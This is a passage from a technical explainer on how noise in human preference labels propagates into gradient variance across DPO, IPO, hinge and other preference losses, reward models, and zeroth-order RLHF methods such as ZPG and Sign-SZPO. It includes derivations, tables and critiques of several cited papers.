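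The label variance $p(1-p)$ depends on people's judgements, whereas the similar-looking $s(1-s)$ depends on the model and measures the curvature of the DPO loss, meaning how fast its slope changes with the margin. The two are equal when the model has learned the pair, so that $s=p$. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and averaging it over the label yields $\beta^2s(1-s)\,dd^\top$ plus a term proportional to $s-p$. At $s=p$ that term vanishes, leaving exactly the covariance of the update. The pairs with the noisiest updates are then also the ones whose loss curves most sharply as the margin changes.

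*LSC-DPO* also reports that, in a DPO run, the mean of $s(1-s)$ was 0.24993 over the first 83 steps and 0.237 afterwards. If these averages run over individual pairs, $s$ was typically within 0.01 of 0.5 at first and about 0.11 away from it later. The table rows with $s=0.5$ are therefore closer to this run than the rows with $s=p=0.95$.

Over the same two periods, the average length of the gradient rose from 29.9 to 90.3. The coefficients can't explain this rise, because their size stays near $\beta/2$ when $s$ is so close to one half. Either the direction vectors grew longer, or the vectors of different pairs began to point in more similar directions. If the vectors became three times as long, the label variance of each update became nine times as large, since it is proportional to $\|d\|^2$. So the training that changes $s$ can also change the variance through $d$, even though $s$ doesn't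 appear in the variance formula.

### Other loss functions

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) groups DPO's loss with others that apply a convex function $f$ to the margin of the winner over the loser. The logistic function gives DPO, a hinge gives SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), and a square gives IPO (identity preference optimisation).

For a pair in fixed order, the loss is $f(u)$ if $z=1$ and $f(-u)$ if $z=0$. A step of gradient descent then multiplies $\nabla u$ by $-f'(u)$ in the first case and by $f'(-u)$ in the second. A quantity with two possible values has a variance of $p(1-p)$ times the squared gap between them, so the coefficient on $\nabla u$ has

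$$\text{mean}=-p\,f'(u)+(1-p)\,f'(-u),\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p)\big[f'(u)+f'(-u)\big]^2.$$

For the logistic loss, $f(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$ and $f'(t)=-\sigma(-t)$, so the bracket is $-[\sigma(-u)+\sigma(u)]=-1$. Since $\nabla u=\beta d$, the formula recovers DPO's total variance, $\beta^2p(1-p)\|d\|^2$.

| Loss | $f(t)$ | Variance of the coefficient on $\nabla u$, divided by $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
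| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-t})$ | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0,\,1-t)$ | 4 if $\lvert u\rvert<1$; 1 if $\lvert u\rvert>1$ |
| Squared (IPO) | $(t-\tfrac12)^2$ | 4 |
| Exponential | $e^{-t}$ | $4\cosh^2u$ |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{t})^2$ | $4s^2(1-s)^2$ |

In this table, the variance is independent of the model's belief only for the logistic and squared losses. With the exponential loss, which Tang and colleagues include as a possible new method, the variance at $u=2$ is 14 times its value at $u=0$, because a label that contradicts a confident model produces a very large gradient. With the Savage loss, which is known for its robustness to outliers, the variance shrinks as the model becomes confident. The mean shrinks as well, so a confident model is slow to correct a mistake.

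Under the hinge loss, while $u$ lies between −1 and 1, a label of 1 gives an update of +1 and a label of 0 gives −1, so the mean is $2p-1$. Once $u$ exceeds 1, a label of 1 has no effect and a label of 0 still gives −1, so the mean is $-(1-p)$. For any $p$ between one half and one, the average update therefore moves the margin towards 1 from both sides. Because the margin settles at the same place for $p=0.51$ and $p=0.99$, it shows only which response is more popular, whereas DPO's resting point also shows how strongly people prefer the first response.

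The original method, from *SLiC-HF* (2023), differs from the version in the table. Its margin is the plain difference of the two log-probabilities, without a reference model or $\beta$, and an adjustable number $\delta$ replaces the 1. The total label variance is therefore $4p(1-p)\|d\|^2$ when the margin's absolute value is less than $\delta$. The method also adds a term that makes texts from the fine-tuning data more likely. The preference label doesn't affect this term, so the term shifts the mean but not the label variance.

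At the first step, the ratio of the mean update to its standard deviation doesn't depend on the choice of loss. With $u=0$, the mean is $(2p-1)|f'(0)|$ and the standard deviation is $2|f'(0)|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $|f'(0)|$ cancels. At $p=0.7$ the ratio is 0.44, as it was for DPO, for every loss in the table except *SLiC-HF*, whose margin doesn't start at zero because it has no reference model. Tang and colleagues require $f'(0)$ to be negative, which ensures that the average first update favours the more popular response.

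### What β does to the noise in IPO

Let $h=u/\beta$ be the difference between the two log-ratios before multiplying by $\beta$. IPO penalises the squared distance between $h$, taken as winner minus loser, and the fixed target $1/(2\beta)$. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to keep the policy near the reference model even when the labels are unanimous. Averaged over both labels, the loss is smallest at $h=(2p-1)/(2\beta)$.

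Papers write this loss with different constants in front. Azar and colleagues use $\beta\big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, calling the parameter $\tau$. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) and *Cal-DPO* (2024) drop the leading $\beta$. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) uses $(\beta h-\frac12)^2$, which is the version without the leading factor multiplied by $\beta^2$. All three have the same minimum, but their label variances depend on $\beta$ differently. Without the leading factor, the derivatives at $h$ and $-h$ add up to $-2/\beta$, so the variance of the coefficient on $d$ is $4p(1-p)/\beta^2$.

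| Loss | Variance of the coefficient on $d$ | Standard deviation at $p=0.7$, $\beta=0.1$ | The same at $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta^2p(1-p)$ | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| IPO as $\big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | $4p(1-p)/\beta^2$ | 9.2 | 92 |
| IPO as $\beta\big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | $4p(1-p)$ | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| IPO as $\big(\beta h-\frac12\big)^2$ | $4\beta^2p(1-p)$ | 0.092 | 0.0092 |

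In the version without a factor, lowering $\beta$ makes IPO's updates noisier and DPO's less noisy. A smaller $\beta$ moves IPO's target further away, and the slope of a squared loss grows with distance. The slope of DPO's loss with respect to $h$ cannot exceed $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 at the same learning rate would make IPO's random steps ten times as large and DPO's a tenth as large.

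However, the constant in front multiplies the mean and the standard deviation equally, so it doesn't change their ratio. Under plain gradient descent, adjusting the learning rate cancels the constant exactly. Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a measure of its recent size, cancels most of it automatically. The difference between the IPO versions mainly causes problems for people who copy a learning rate from one codebase to another.

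Azar and colleagues mention a reduction in variance that comes from counting every comparison in both orders. It's worth working out, because it doesn't concern the label. Their derivation starts from the loss $(h-z/\beta)^2$, which treats the two responses differently depending on which one comes first. If a coin toss decides the order, the coefficient on $d$ has variance

$$\frac{4p(1-p)}{\beta^2}+\frac{1}{\beta^2}.$$

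The second term comes from the coin toss, and averaging over both orders removes it. This halves the variance at $p=0.5$ and reduces it by more than half for clearer preferences. The first term is label noise, which the averaging doesn't change. DPO doesn't need the averaging because its loss is the same in either order.

Experiments give mixed evidence on how much the choice of loss matters. Tang and colleagues found similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model for all their losses, as long as they tuned $\beta$ for each. In the *LSC-DPO* benchmarks, Llama3-8B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 19.2% with DPO and 8.6% with IPO. Neither comparison isolates the effect of label noise, and unequal tuning might explain the gap between DPO and IPO.

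### When the pair is random too

So far $d$ has been constant. In real training each step draws new pairs, and $p$, $s$ and $d$ all change with them. The covariance then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v)=\mathbb{E}\big[\beta^2p(1-p)\,dd^\top\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\beta(p-s)\,d\big).$$

The first part is the label noise, averaged over pairs. The second comes from differences between pairs and would remain even if every label were perfectly predictable. Collecting more labels per pair reduces only the first part. If the model reaches $s=p$ on every pair, the second part vanishes, leaving only label noise.

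*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the variance differently. It writes each gradient with the winner first, as a weight multiplied by a direction, and attributes variation in the direction mainly to complex prompts and variation in the weight mainly to pairs of similar quality. This doesn't work for label noise, because flipping the label swaps the winner and the loser, which reverses the direction. At $s=0.5$ the weight is one half with either label, so all of the label noise is in the direction, even when the labels are noisy because the two responses are equally good.

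Their explanation for similar pairs has another problem. They argue that the margin of such pairs fluctuates near zero and that this makes the weight vary widely between 0 and 1. But a margin near zero gives a weight near one half. Margins from −0.2 to 0.2, for example, give weights from only 0.45 to 0.55.

Li and colleagues also measured the variance of the gradient's length over one epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. It was 5.4 times as large for the most complex prompts with the highest "distinguishability" as for the simplest prompts with the lowest. They define distinguishability as the gap between the two responses' quality scores, so clear pairs seem to have noisier gradients, the opposite of what they argue. The table might instead use their difficulty ranks, which run the other way. In either case, label noise contributes almost nothing to this variance while $s$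 is near one half, so we can't tell from these figures how noisy the labels were.

Models that reason before they answer add another source of randomness. The probability of a final answer depends on the reasoning before it, which the model samples anew each time, so $s$ and $d$ can vary even for a fixed pair of answers. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) compares five sampled responses per question with reasoning switched on and five with it off, and presents the results as support for the claim that sampled reasoning increases gradient variance. The evidence is indirect because the paper compares the log-probabilities and lengths of responses, but the mechanism is plausible.

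*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) studies a different variance with a similar name, preference variance (PVar), which measures how much the preference probability varies across pairs of responses to the same prompt. The paper proves an upper bound on the size of a prompt's average DPO gradient that depends on PVar, response length and the model's sensitivity to its parameters.

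PVar is close to the opposite of label variance. Draw two responses independently from the same source. By symmetry, the first wins half the time overall, so its label has a total variance of one quarter, and

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]+\mathrm{Var}(p)=\tfrac14.$$

The first term is the average label variance and the second is PVar, computed from people's preference probabilities. If every pair of responses splits people evenly, the label variance is 0.25 and PVar is zero, and these values are swapped if people are unanimous about every pair.

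### When no model can match the preferences

When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, no policy can reach $s=p$ on every pair at once.

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best that DPO can do is to give all three responses the same implied reward, so that $s=0.5$ for every pair. Each pair then has an average update of $0.2\beta d$, with a standard deviation of $0.458\beta\|d\|$. None of these averages is zero, but the direction vectors cancel around the circle:

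$$d_{AB}+d_{BC}+d_{CA}=(g_A-g_B)+(g_B-g_C)+(g_C-g_A)=0,$$

where $g_A$, $g_B$ and $g_C$ are the gradients of the three log-probabilities. Training stays put on average because the pairs pull against one another, not because the model has learned them. The average loss remains at $\log2\approx0.693$, while a model free to set each pair's probability separately could reach 0.611. Wills and colleagues prove that, for bounded preferences, this kind of excess loss is at least proportional to the average squared sum of log-odds around such triangles. Collecting more labels would measure the three probabilities more precisely, but it wouldn't bring any pair's average update closer to zero.

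## How does label noise reach the policy through a reward model or live comparisons?

DPO usually trains on responses from an existing dataset. A developer can instead have the current policy write two new responses, ask a person to choose between them, and update the policy before the next comparison. Or the developer can fit a reward model to a finite set of labels and use its scores for everything the policy writes afterwards. One label for a given pair has variance $p(1-p)$ in both cases. Live comparisons keep supplying new labels that average out the noise, but a finished reward model gets no new labels to correct the errors that noise caused.

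### One live comparison

Draw $y_1$ and $y_2$ independently from the policy for the same prompt, obtain the label $z$, and move the parameters along

$$v=\left(z-\tfrac12\right)d.$$

This rule raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a fixed coefficient. To see what it does on average, let $W(\theta)$ be the probability that a response from the policy beats one from a frozen copy of the same policy. If the copy also changed with $\theta$, $W$ would always be 1/2, because any policy beats itself half the time. Only the first response depends on $\theta$, so $\nabla W=\mathbb{E}[p\,g_1]$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities.

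The average update is $\mathbb{E}[(p-\frac12)(g_1-g_2)]$. The terms with $\frac12$ vanish, because a policy's probabilities always sum to one and the average of $g$ is therefore zero. Exchanging the names of the two responses turns $p$ into $1-p$, so $\mathbb{E}[p\,g_2]=\mathbb{E}[(1-p)\,g_1]=-\mathbb{E}[p\,g_1]$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[v]=2\,\mathbb{E}[p\,g_1]=2\nabla W.$$

On average, then, a live comparison moves the policy in the direction that most quickly raises the probability that its responses are preferred to the current policy's. DPO's coefficient at $s=0.5$ is $\beta(z-\frac12)$, so the first DPO step on responses drawn from the reference policy is the same update multiplied by $\beta$. A constant flip rate $\varepsilon$ multiplies the average update by $1-2\varepsilon$ without changing its direction.

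Raising the chance of winning isn't the same as raising the average reward. If Bradley-Terry holds and the reward gaps are small, $p$ is close to one half plus a quarter of the gap, and the average update is about half the gradient of the expected reward. With large gaps, the average update and that gradient can point in different directions, because a win counts the same whatever its margin.

The covariance has the same two parts as for randomly drawn pairs, now with $\beta=1$ and $s=\frac12$, and the second part comes from which responses the policy happens to write:

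$$\mathrm{Cov}(v)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,dd^\top\big]}_{\text{label}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big((p-\tfrac12)\,d\big)}_{\text{sampled responses}}.$$

If $\|d\|$ is unrelated to $p$, label noise again makes up about 55% of the average squared length of the update at the InstructGPT labellers' level of agreement. Replacing each label with its exact probability would therefore cut the standard deviation by only about a third.

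A single label is enough for an unbiased update here because $v$ is linear in $z$. Fitting a reward is nonlinear, so label noise has a different effect there.

### From labels to a fitted reward

Suppose $n$ people label one pair and a reward model is free to fit that pair alone. The best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds of the vote share, $\hat\Delta=\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$. The vote share has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The slope of the log-odds at $p$ is $1/[p(1-p)]$, and a small error is multiplied by this slope, so

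$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)\approx\frac{1}{[p(1-p)]^2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}=\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

The label variance has moved to the denominator. Pairs that split people evenly give the noisiest single updates but the most precise reward gaps. With 50 labels per pair:

| $p$ | Standard deviation of one label | Standard deviation of the vote share | True reward gap | Standard deviation of the fitted gap |
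|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.065 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.031 | 2.94 | 0.65 |

The vote share varies less at $p=0.95$ than at 0.7, but the logistic curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in the share implies a large change in the reward gap. A rise from 0.95 to 0.98 moves the gap from 2.94 to 3.89. The error is nevertheless a smaller proportion of the true gap at 0.95 (22%) than at 0.7 (36%).

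The formula is an approximation that gets worse near unanimity. At $p=0.95$, all 50 labels agree 8% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite. With one label per pair, as in much real data, the best-fitting gap is always infinite. Reward models avoid infinite gaps because all pairs share the same parameters and because developers stop training early.

Sharing also spreads the noise. If the reward is linear in some features of the text, and $a_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, the fitted weights have covariance of roughly

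$$\Big(\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,a_ia_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

An unlucky label on one email summary therefore shifts the scores of other summaries that nobody compared. These scores are precise when people have labeled many similar pairs, but the score of a response that differs from the labeled ones in an unusual way can be very uncertain.

### The error stays in place

Once the reward model is trained, its error is fixed for each response. If a policy writes only the two email summaries, each half the time, and the policy gradient uses the average reward as its baseline (the number subtracted from each score), either summary produces the same update, $\frac14\hat\Delta\,d$, so sampling adds no variance. But if the fitted gap $\hat\Delta$ is 1.16 when it should be 0.85, every update is 36% too large, however many responses the policy writes.

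With few labels, the direction can also be wrong. At $p=0.7$ and $n=5$, there is a 16% chance that most of the labels favour the longer summary, and all later training would then push the policy towards it. Five live labels can mislead a policy just as badly, but later labels are new draws and on average move it back towards the shorter summary.

A small $\beta$ makes the final policy very sensitive to the error. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, so with $\beta=0.1$ a one-standard-deviation error of 0.31 changes the odds between the two summaries by a factor of 22. DPO trained to convergence on the same 50 labels is just as sensitive, because it fits the same vote share and arrives at the same odds.

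For $K$ independent rollouts, meaning responses that the policy samples during training, the variance of the averaged policy gradient is

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{labels}}\big[\text{variance over rollouts}\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{\text{labels}}\big(\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]\big).$$

More rollouts reduce only the first term. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, work that first term out exactly. With $B$ prompts and $G$ responses to each, it is

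$$\frac{1}{BG}\,\mathbf H+\frac{G-1}{BG}\,\mathbf C,$$

where $\mathbf H$ is the covariance of one response's gradient and $\mathbf C$ is the covariance between two responses to the same prompt. As $G$ grows, this falls only to $\mathbf C/B$, because extra responses don't make up for having few prompts.

They also prove that their gradient estimate is unbiased for the reward the developer supplies, whether that comes from a reward model or from checking answers. That reward may differ from the one people have in mind. Their learning-rate rule takes larger steps when the gradient's signal is strong relative to its noise. This suits the mathematics problems they tested it on, which have checkable answers. With a learned reward, a consistent error counts as signal, so the rule could take large steps in a wrong direction.

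### Penalising uncertain rewards

If some scores are less certain than others, training could give them less weight. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, measure the uncertainty by training ten reward heads, or output layers, on the same data. They first partly trained a reward model built on Gemma-2B-it, using about 50,000 preference pairs. Then they froze everything below its output layer and trained the ten heads in parallel. On the accepted responses of a standard reward-model benchmark, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4. The gaps between accepted and rejected responses also varied, so the heads differ by more than a constant.

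This spread doesn't measure label noise, because all ten heads were trained on the same labels. If those labels happened to favour the wrong response, the heads could all give similar wrong scores. The loss of a linear output layer on frozen features is convex, so heads trained to convergence would give the same scores wherever the data determine them. Their disagreement probably reflects different starting points and early stopping. Training each head on a different resample of the comparisons would come closer to measuring label noise.

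Banerjee and Gopalan use the variance to weight the KL penalty, so that the policy pays more for changing the probability of a response with an uncertain score:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]\le\epsilon.$$

Here $\sigma^2(x,y)$ is the variance of a score, not the logistic function. They state that the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/(\beta\sigma^2)}$. That can't be right in general, because adding 10 to every reward would change the policy, although it changes no preference. Solving the problem with a Lagrange multiplier gives

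$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-c(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\Big),$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The constant drops out only if all responses to a prompt are equally uncertain, and then the weighting does nothing that a different $\beta$ couldn't do.

They also prove that, in a version with a squared-distance constraint, the cautious policy is less likely than the ordinary one to end up worse than the reference. The proof assumes that reward errors are Gaussian, have mean zero, and are independent across responses. A fitted reward violates independence because a label that raises one response's score lowers the other's. Systematic label flips would violate the zero-mean assumption.

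The experiment used GPT-2 on film reviews, with responses of at most ten tokens. Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 policies with each method, matched the two sets on KL divergence, and scored them with a larger reward model.

| Policies | Mean score | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Variance-weighted PPO | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Plain PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The weighting cut both the variance and the improvement by four-fifths. If the scores are roughly normal, about 39% of the cautious policies fall below the reference's mean, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the theorem. Caution did reduce the risk of large losses: on the same assumption, about 0.2% of the cautious policies would score below −0.1, compared with 4% of the others. So the method may suit a developer who can do only one run and wants to avoid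 a large loss, but it's a poor way to get a better policy on average.

### One score for a long response

A reward model normally scores the whole response, while the policy chose each token separately. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that a single score at the end amplifies variance over long responses, especially for early tokens. The quantity they study is a token's advantage, the coefficient that multiplies the gradient of its log-probability:

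$$A_t=\gamma^{T-t}R-V(s_t).$$

$R$ is the score, $T$ the length of the response, and $V(s_t)$ a prediction of the score from the text so far. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually 1 or just below. The exact variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_t)=\gamma^{2(T-t)}\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(V)-2\gamma^{T-t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,V).$$

Chen and colleagues drop $\mathrm{Var}(V)$, which leaves a valid lower bound. They then assume that the covariance is small early in training and conclude that earlier tokens have substantially larger variance. That conclusion does not follow, because the term $\gamma^{2(T-t)}\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is the same for every token when $\gamma=1$ and smaller for earlier tokens when $\gamma<1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, its value 200 tokens before the end is under 2% of its value at the last token.

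Early tokens can have noisier advantages, but this pattern depends on a large covariance between the score $R$ and the prediction $V$, contrary to their assumption of a small one. If $V$ is a perfect prediction and $\gamma=1$, then $\mathrm{Cov}(R,V)=\mathrm{Var}(V)$, and the variance of the advantage is $\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Var}(V)$. At the first token there is little text to base a prediction on, so almost all the variance of the score remains. Near the end, most of it is gone.

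Long responses give noisier updates because each update is a sum over tokens. Each token's gradient averages zero given the text before it, so if every token had the same constant coefficient, the cross terms between tokens would vanish and the variance of the sum would grow in proportion to the response's length. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the squared norm of the gradient, using extra assumptions about how the tokens' gradients correlate.

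Their remedy divides the score first among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. They prove that the shares add up to the original score and that the resulting multipliers are bounded. They give only a verbal argument that the division reduces variance, without comparing the variance before and after.

The algorithm they actually train with makes the claim doubtful. It multiplies the advantage of the whole response by a non-negative factor for each token, so an error in the score still pushes every token in the same direction. Before clipping, the factors average 1, so their squares average at least 1. If the tokens' gradients are uncorrelated and equally long, uneven factors make the squared update larger on average, not smaller.

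In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4o-mini preferred the new method's answers in about 53% of comparisons and ordinary PPO's in 36.5%. The evidence that the method makes training more stable is weaker. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average step-to-step change in the training objective was 0.001 with their method and 0.011 with ordinary PPO, but the reported spreads were larger than these averages, at 0.013 and 0.034. In the later window, the average change was only about a third smaller with their method, although they describe an order-of-magnitude reduction in both windows. Reward scores within a batch varied more with their method in both windows, which isn't necessarily a fault, since the policy also learns from differences between scores. The method may well produce better answers, but neither the theory nor these measurements show that it does so by reducing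 label noise. Chen and colleagues say that dividing up a score can't correct a reward model's errors.

### Asking a panel for the gradient

Some methods return to live comparisons and skip the reward model altogether. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, designed theirs, ZPG, for tasks in which chance affects what happens after each action. DPO's derivation doesn't cover such tasks. People here compare trajectories, which are records of what an agent did in one attempt. "Zeroth-order" means that the method estimates a gradient from values of a function, without differentiating it. Each update has five steps:

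1. Pick a random direction $\omega$ of length 1 among the policy's $k$ parameters, and form a second policy with parameters $\theta+\mu\omega$.
2. Run both policies $N$ times to get $N$ pairs of trajectories.
3. Show each pair to $M$ evaluators and record the share $\hat p$ who prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory. Trim shares that are too close to 0 or 1.
4. Convert each share into a reward gap with the inverse of the link function, the curve that turns reward gaps into preference probabilities. For Bradley-Terry the link is $\sigma$ and the gap is $\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$.
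5. Average the $N$ gaps, multiply the result by $\frac{k}{\mu}\omega$, and move the parameters along it.

Let $V(\theta)$ now be the policy's average reward. For a small perturbation, the average gap is about $\mu\,\omega\cdot\nabla V$, so dividing by $\mu$ gives the slope in the direction $\omega$. A random direction captures on average $1/k$ of the gradient, and the factor $k$ corrects for this.

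Step 4 is the reward-model calculation again, with a panel of $M$ in place of $n$ labels, so each converted gap has a variance of about $1/[Mp(1-p)]$. It also has a bias. Because the log-odds curve bends, errors in the vote share don't cancel after conversion, and the gap comes out too large on average by roughly

$$\frac{2p-1}{2M\,p(1-p)}.$$

With 50 evaluators and $p=0.7$, the bias is about 0.02 on a true gap of 0.85. Using more trajectory pairs averages out the variance but not this bias.

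Step 5 multiplies both errors by $k/\mu$. Zeroth-order methods normally make $\mu$ very small, but here that brings the two policies closer together and shrinks the gap the panel has to detect, without reducing the noise in the votes. Zhang and Ying therefore use a moderate $\mu$.

Their analysis allows for a bias of order $1/\sqrt M$ that grows with $k/\mu$. This is probably too pessimistic for Bradley-Terry. The bias has opposite signs at $p$ and $1-p$, and two nearly identical policies beat each other about equally often, so the biases of different pairs mostly cancel. The variance doesn't cancel, and that alone is a good reason to avoid a tiny $\mu$.

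After $T$ updates, with trajectories of $H$ steps, they prove that the average squared length of the true gradient is at most of order

$$\frac{Hk}{T}+\frac{k^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt M}+\frac{Hk\sqrt k}{\sqrt N}.$$

A gradient near zero means that the policy has stopped improving locally, though a better policy may exist elsewhere. The middle term is the error from having a finite number of evaluators. If the number of parameters doubles, keeping this term the same requires about 16 times as many evaluators. The total number of votes needed to bring the squared gradient below $\epsilon$ grows as $k^8H^3/\epsilon^5$, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is too many for the guarantee to be practical for a language model.

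Zhang and Ying's experiment, a small grid world with simulated evaluators, used 1,000 trajectory pairs and 1,000 votes on each pair, for a million votes per update. ZPG ended with an average return of 1.94 ± 0.09, compared with 1.80 ± 0.09 for PPO with a reward model. With so many votes per pair, this comparison hardly tests label noise. A second experiment, which split the work into parallel blocks with a smaller panel for each, is more informative. Using more blocks sped up learning but led to a worse final policy, which they attribute to the greater bias.

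### Keeping only the sign of the vote

Step 4 also requires the link function, and nobody knows the true one for people. Zhang and Ying removed the conversion in a June 2025 preprint, *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*. The 2026 version, *Sign-SZPO*, takes a majority vote over $N$ comparisons and moves the parameters along $\omega$ if the perturbed policy wins and along $-\omega$ if it loses.

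The link only has to be smooth and symmetric, rise with the reward gap, and equal one half at a gap of zero. The side of one half on which the votes fall then shows which policy is better, whatever the exact curve. If the vote is always correct and $\omega$ comes from a normal distribution, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\omega\cdot\nabla V)\,\omega\big]=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\nabla V}{\|\nabla V\|}.$$

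The gradient estimate points in the right direction but always has the same length, so the learning rate has to shrink over time for the policy to converge.

The sign can also be wrong in a way that more votes don't fix. Suppose the perturbed policy does 1 point better in nine attempts out of ten and 20 points worse in the tenth. Its average return is 1.1 points lower, yet under Bradley-Terry it wins about 66% of comparisons, so a larger vote is more likely to give the wrong sign. ZPG could in principle detect the rare large loss, because it estimates the size of each gap before averaging.

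Zhang and Ying deal with this by having evaluators compare batches of $D$ trajectories, since the average return of a large batch is close to the policy's true average. They concede that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately. Their bound on the average length of the gradient, leaving out logarithmic factors, is of order

$$\sqrt k\left(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon^*_D}\right).$$

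Here $\sigma'(0)$ is the slope of the link function at a gap of zero, and $\varepsilon^*_D$, which is at most of order $H/\sqrt D$, is the smallest difference between policies that comparisons of batches can reliably detect. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many votes. For Bradley-Terry, the factor in that term is now 2, down from 4 in the 2025 preprint, where it was $\max\{1/\sigma'(0),1\}$.

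The experiments used one pair of trajectories per update, far fewer than the bound requires. Zhang and Ying trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 50 random seeds. They simulated preferences first with a logistic link function and then with a linear one. The methods that need a link function used a logistic one in both cases.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
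|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

A single vote can work because it is right slightly more often than not. When the reward gaps are small, the average of $(2z-1)\,\omega$ is about $2\mu\,\sigma'(0)\nabla V$, which points along the gradient. This is the live comparison from the start of the section, with a random direction in place of $d$. Each update is very noisy, because its squared length averages $k$, the number of parameters, which is several thousand in these networks. The policy therefore improves only through averaging over many updates.

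PPO with a reward model did much worse. Zhang and Ying report that its learned reward kept rising while its true return fell below that of the starting policy. One would expect this from optimising a reward with errors in it, although tuning may also partly explain such low scores.

Zhang and Ying attribute Sign-SZPO's robustness to the wrong link to its use of the sign. Under the linear link, it lost about 50 points on each robot, while ZPG lost 388 and 248. But if each pair received only one vote, as their description suggests, ZPG's vote share was always 0 or 1. After trimming, the inverse link converts these two values into numbers of equal size and opposite sign, and a wrong link changes only their size. ZPG would then be the sign method with a different step length, so its larger losses must have come from the step length or another implementation detail. Testing whether the inverse-link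 conversion itself causes harm would require several votes per pair.

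## What happens to the noise over batches, repeated passes and many steps?

When people are nearly evenly split, a single vote is barely more reliable than a coin toss. The simulated robots trained on single votes improved only because training averaged thousands of votes. How well averaging works depends on whether each label is new and whether the labels push the parameters along the same line.

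### How many labels a batch needs

Suppose $B$ people judge the same two email summaries independently, and one update averages their labels. The average coefficient has mean $\beta(p-s)$. Variances of independent labels add, so its standard deviation is $\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)/B}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

$$R=\frac{\sqrt B\,|p-s|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

and it reaches 1 when $B=p(1-p)/(p-s)^2$.

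| $p$ | $s$ | Labels needed for $R=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 96 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 2,400 |

A ratio of 1 is a modest standard. Reaching it takes 24 labels when $p=0.6$ and $s=0.5$, and the update still goes the wrong way in 11% of batches and is zero in another 10% because the votes tie. Doubling the ratio takes four times as many labels. Recording errors also increase the number of labels needed, because they replace $p$ with $q$. If a tenth of the labels are flipped, $q$ is 0.58 and a ratio of 1 takes 38 labels instead of 24.

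In the last three rows, the signal shrinks with $p-s$ as the model learns while the noise stays the same, so no fixed batch size is large enough all the way to $s=p$. The weak signal matters less by then, since a model at $s=0.59$ has little left to learn about this pair.

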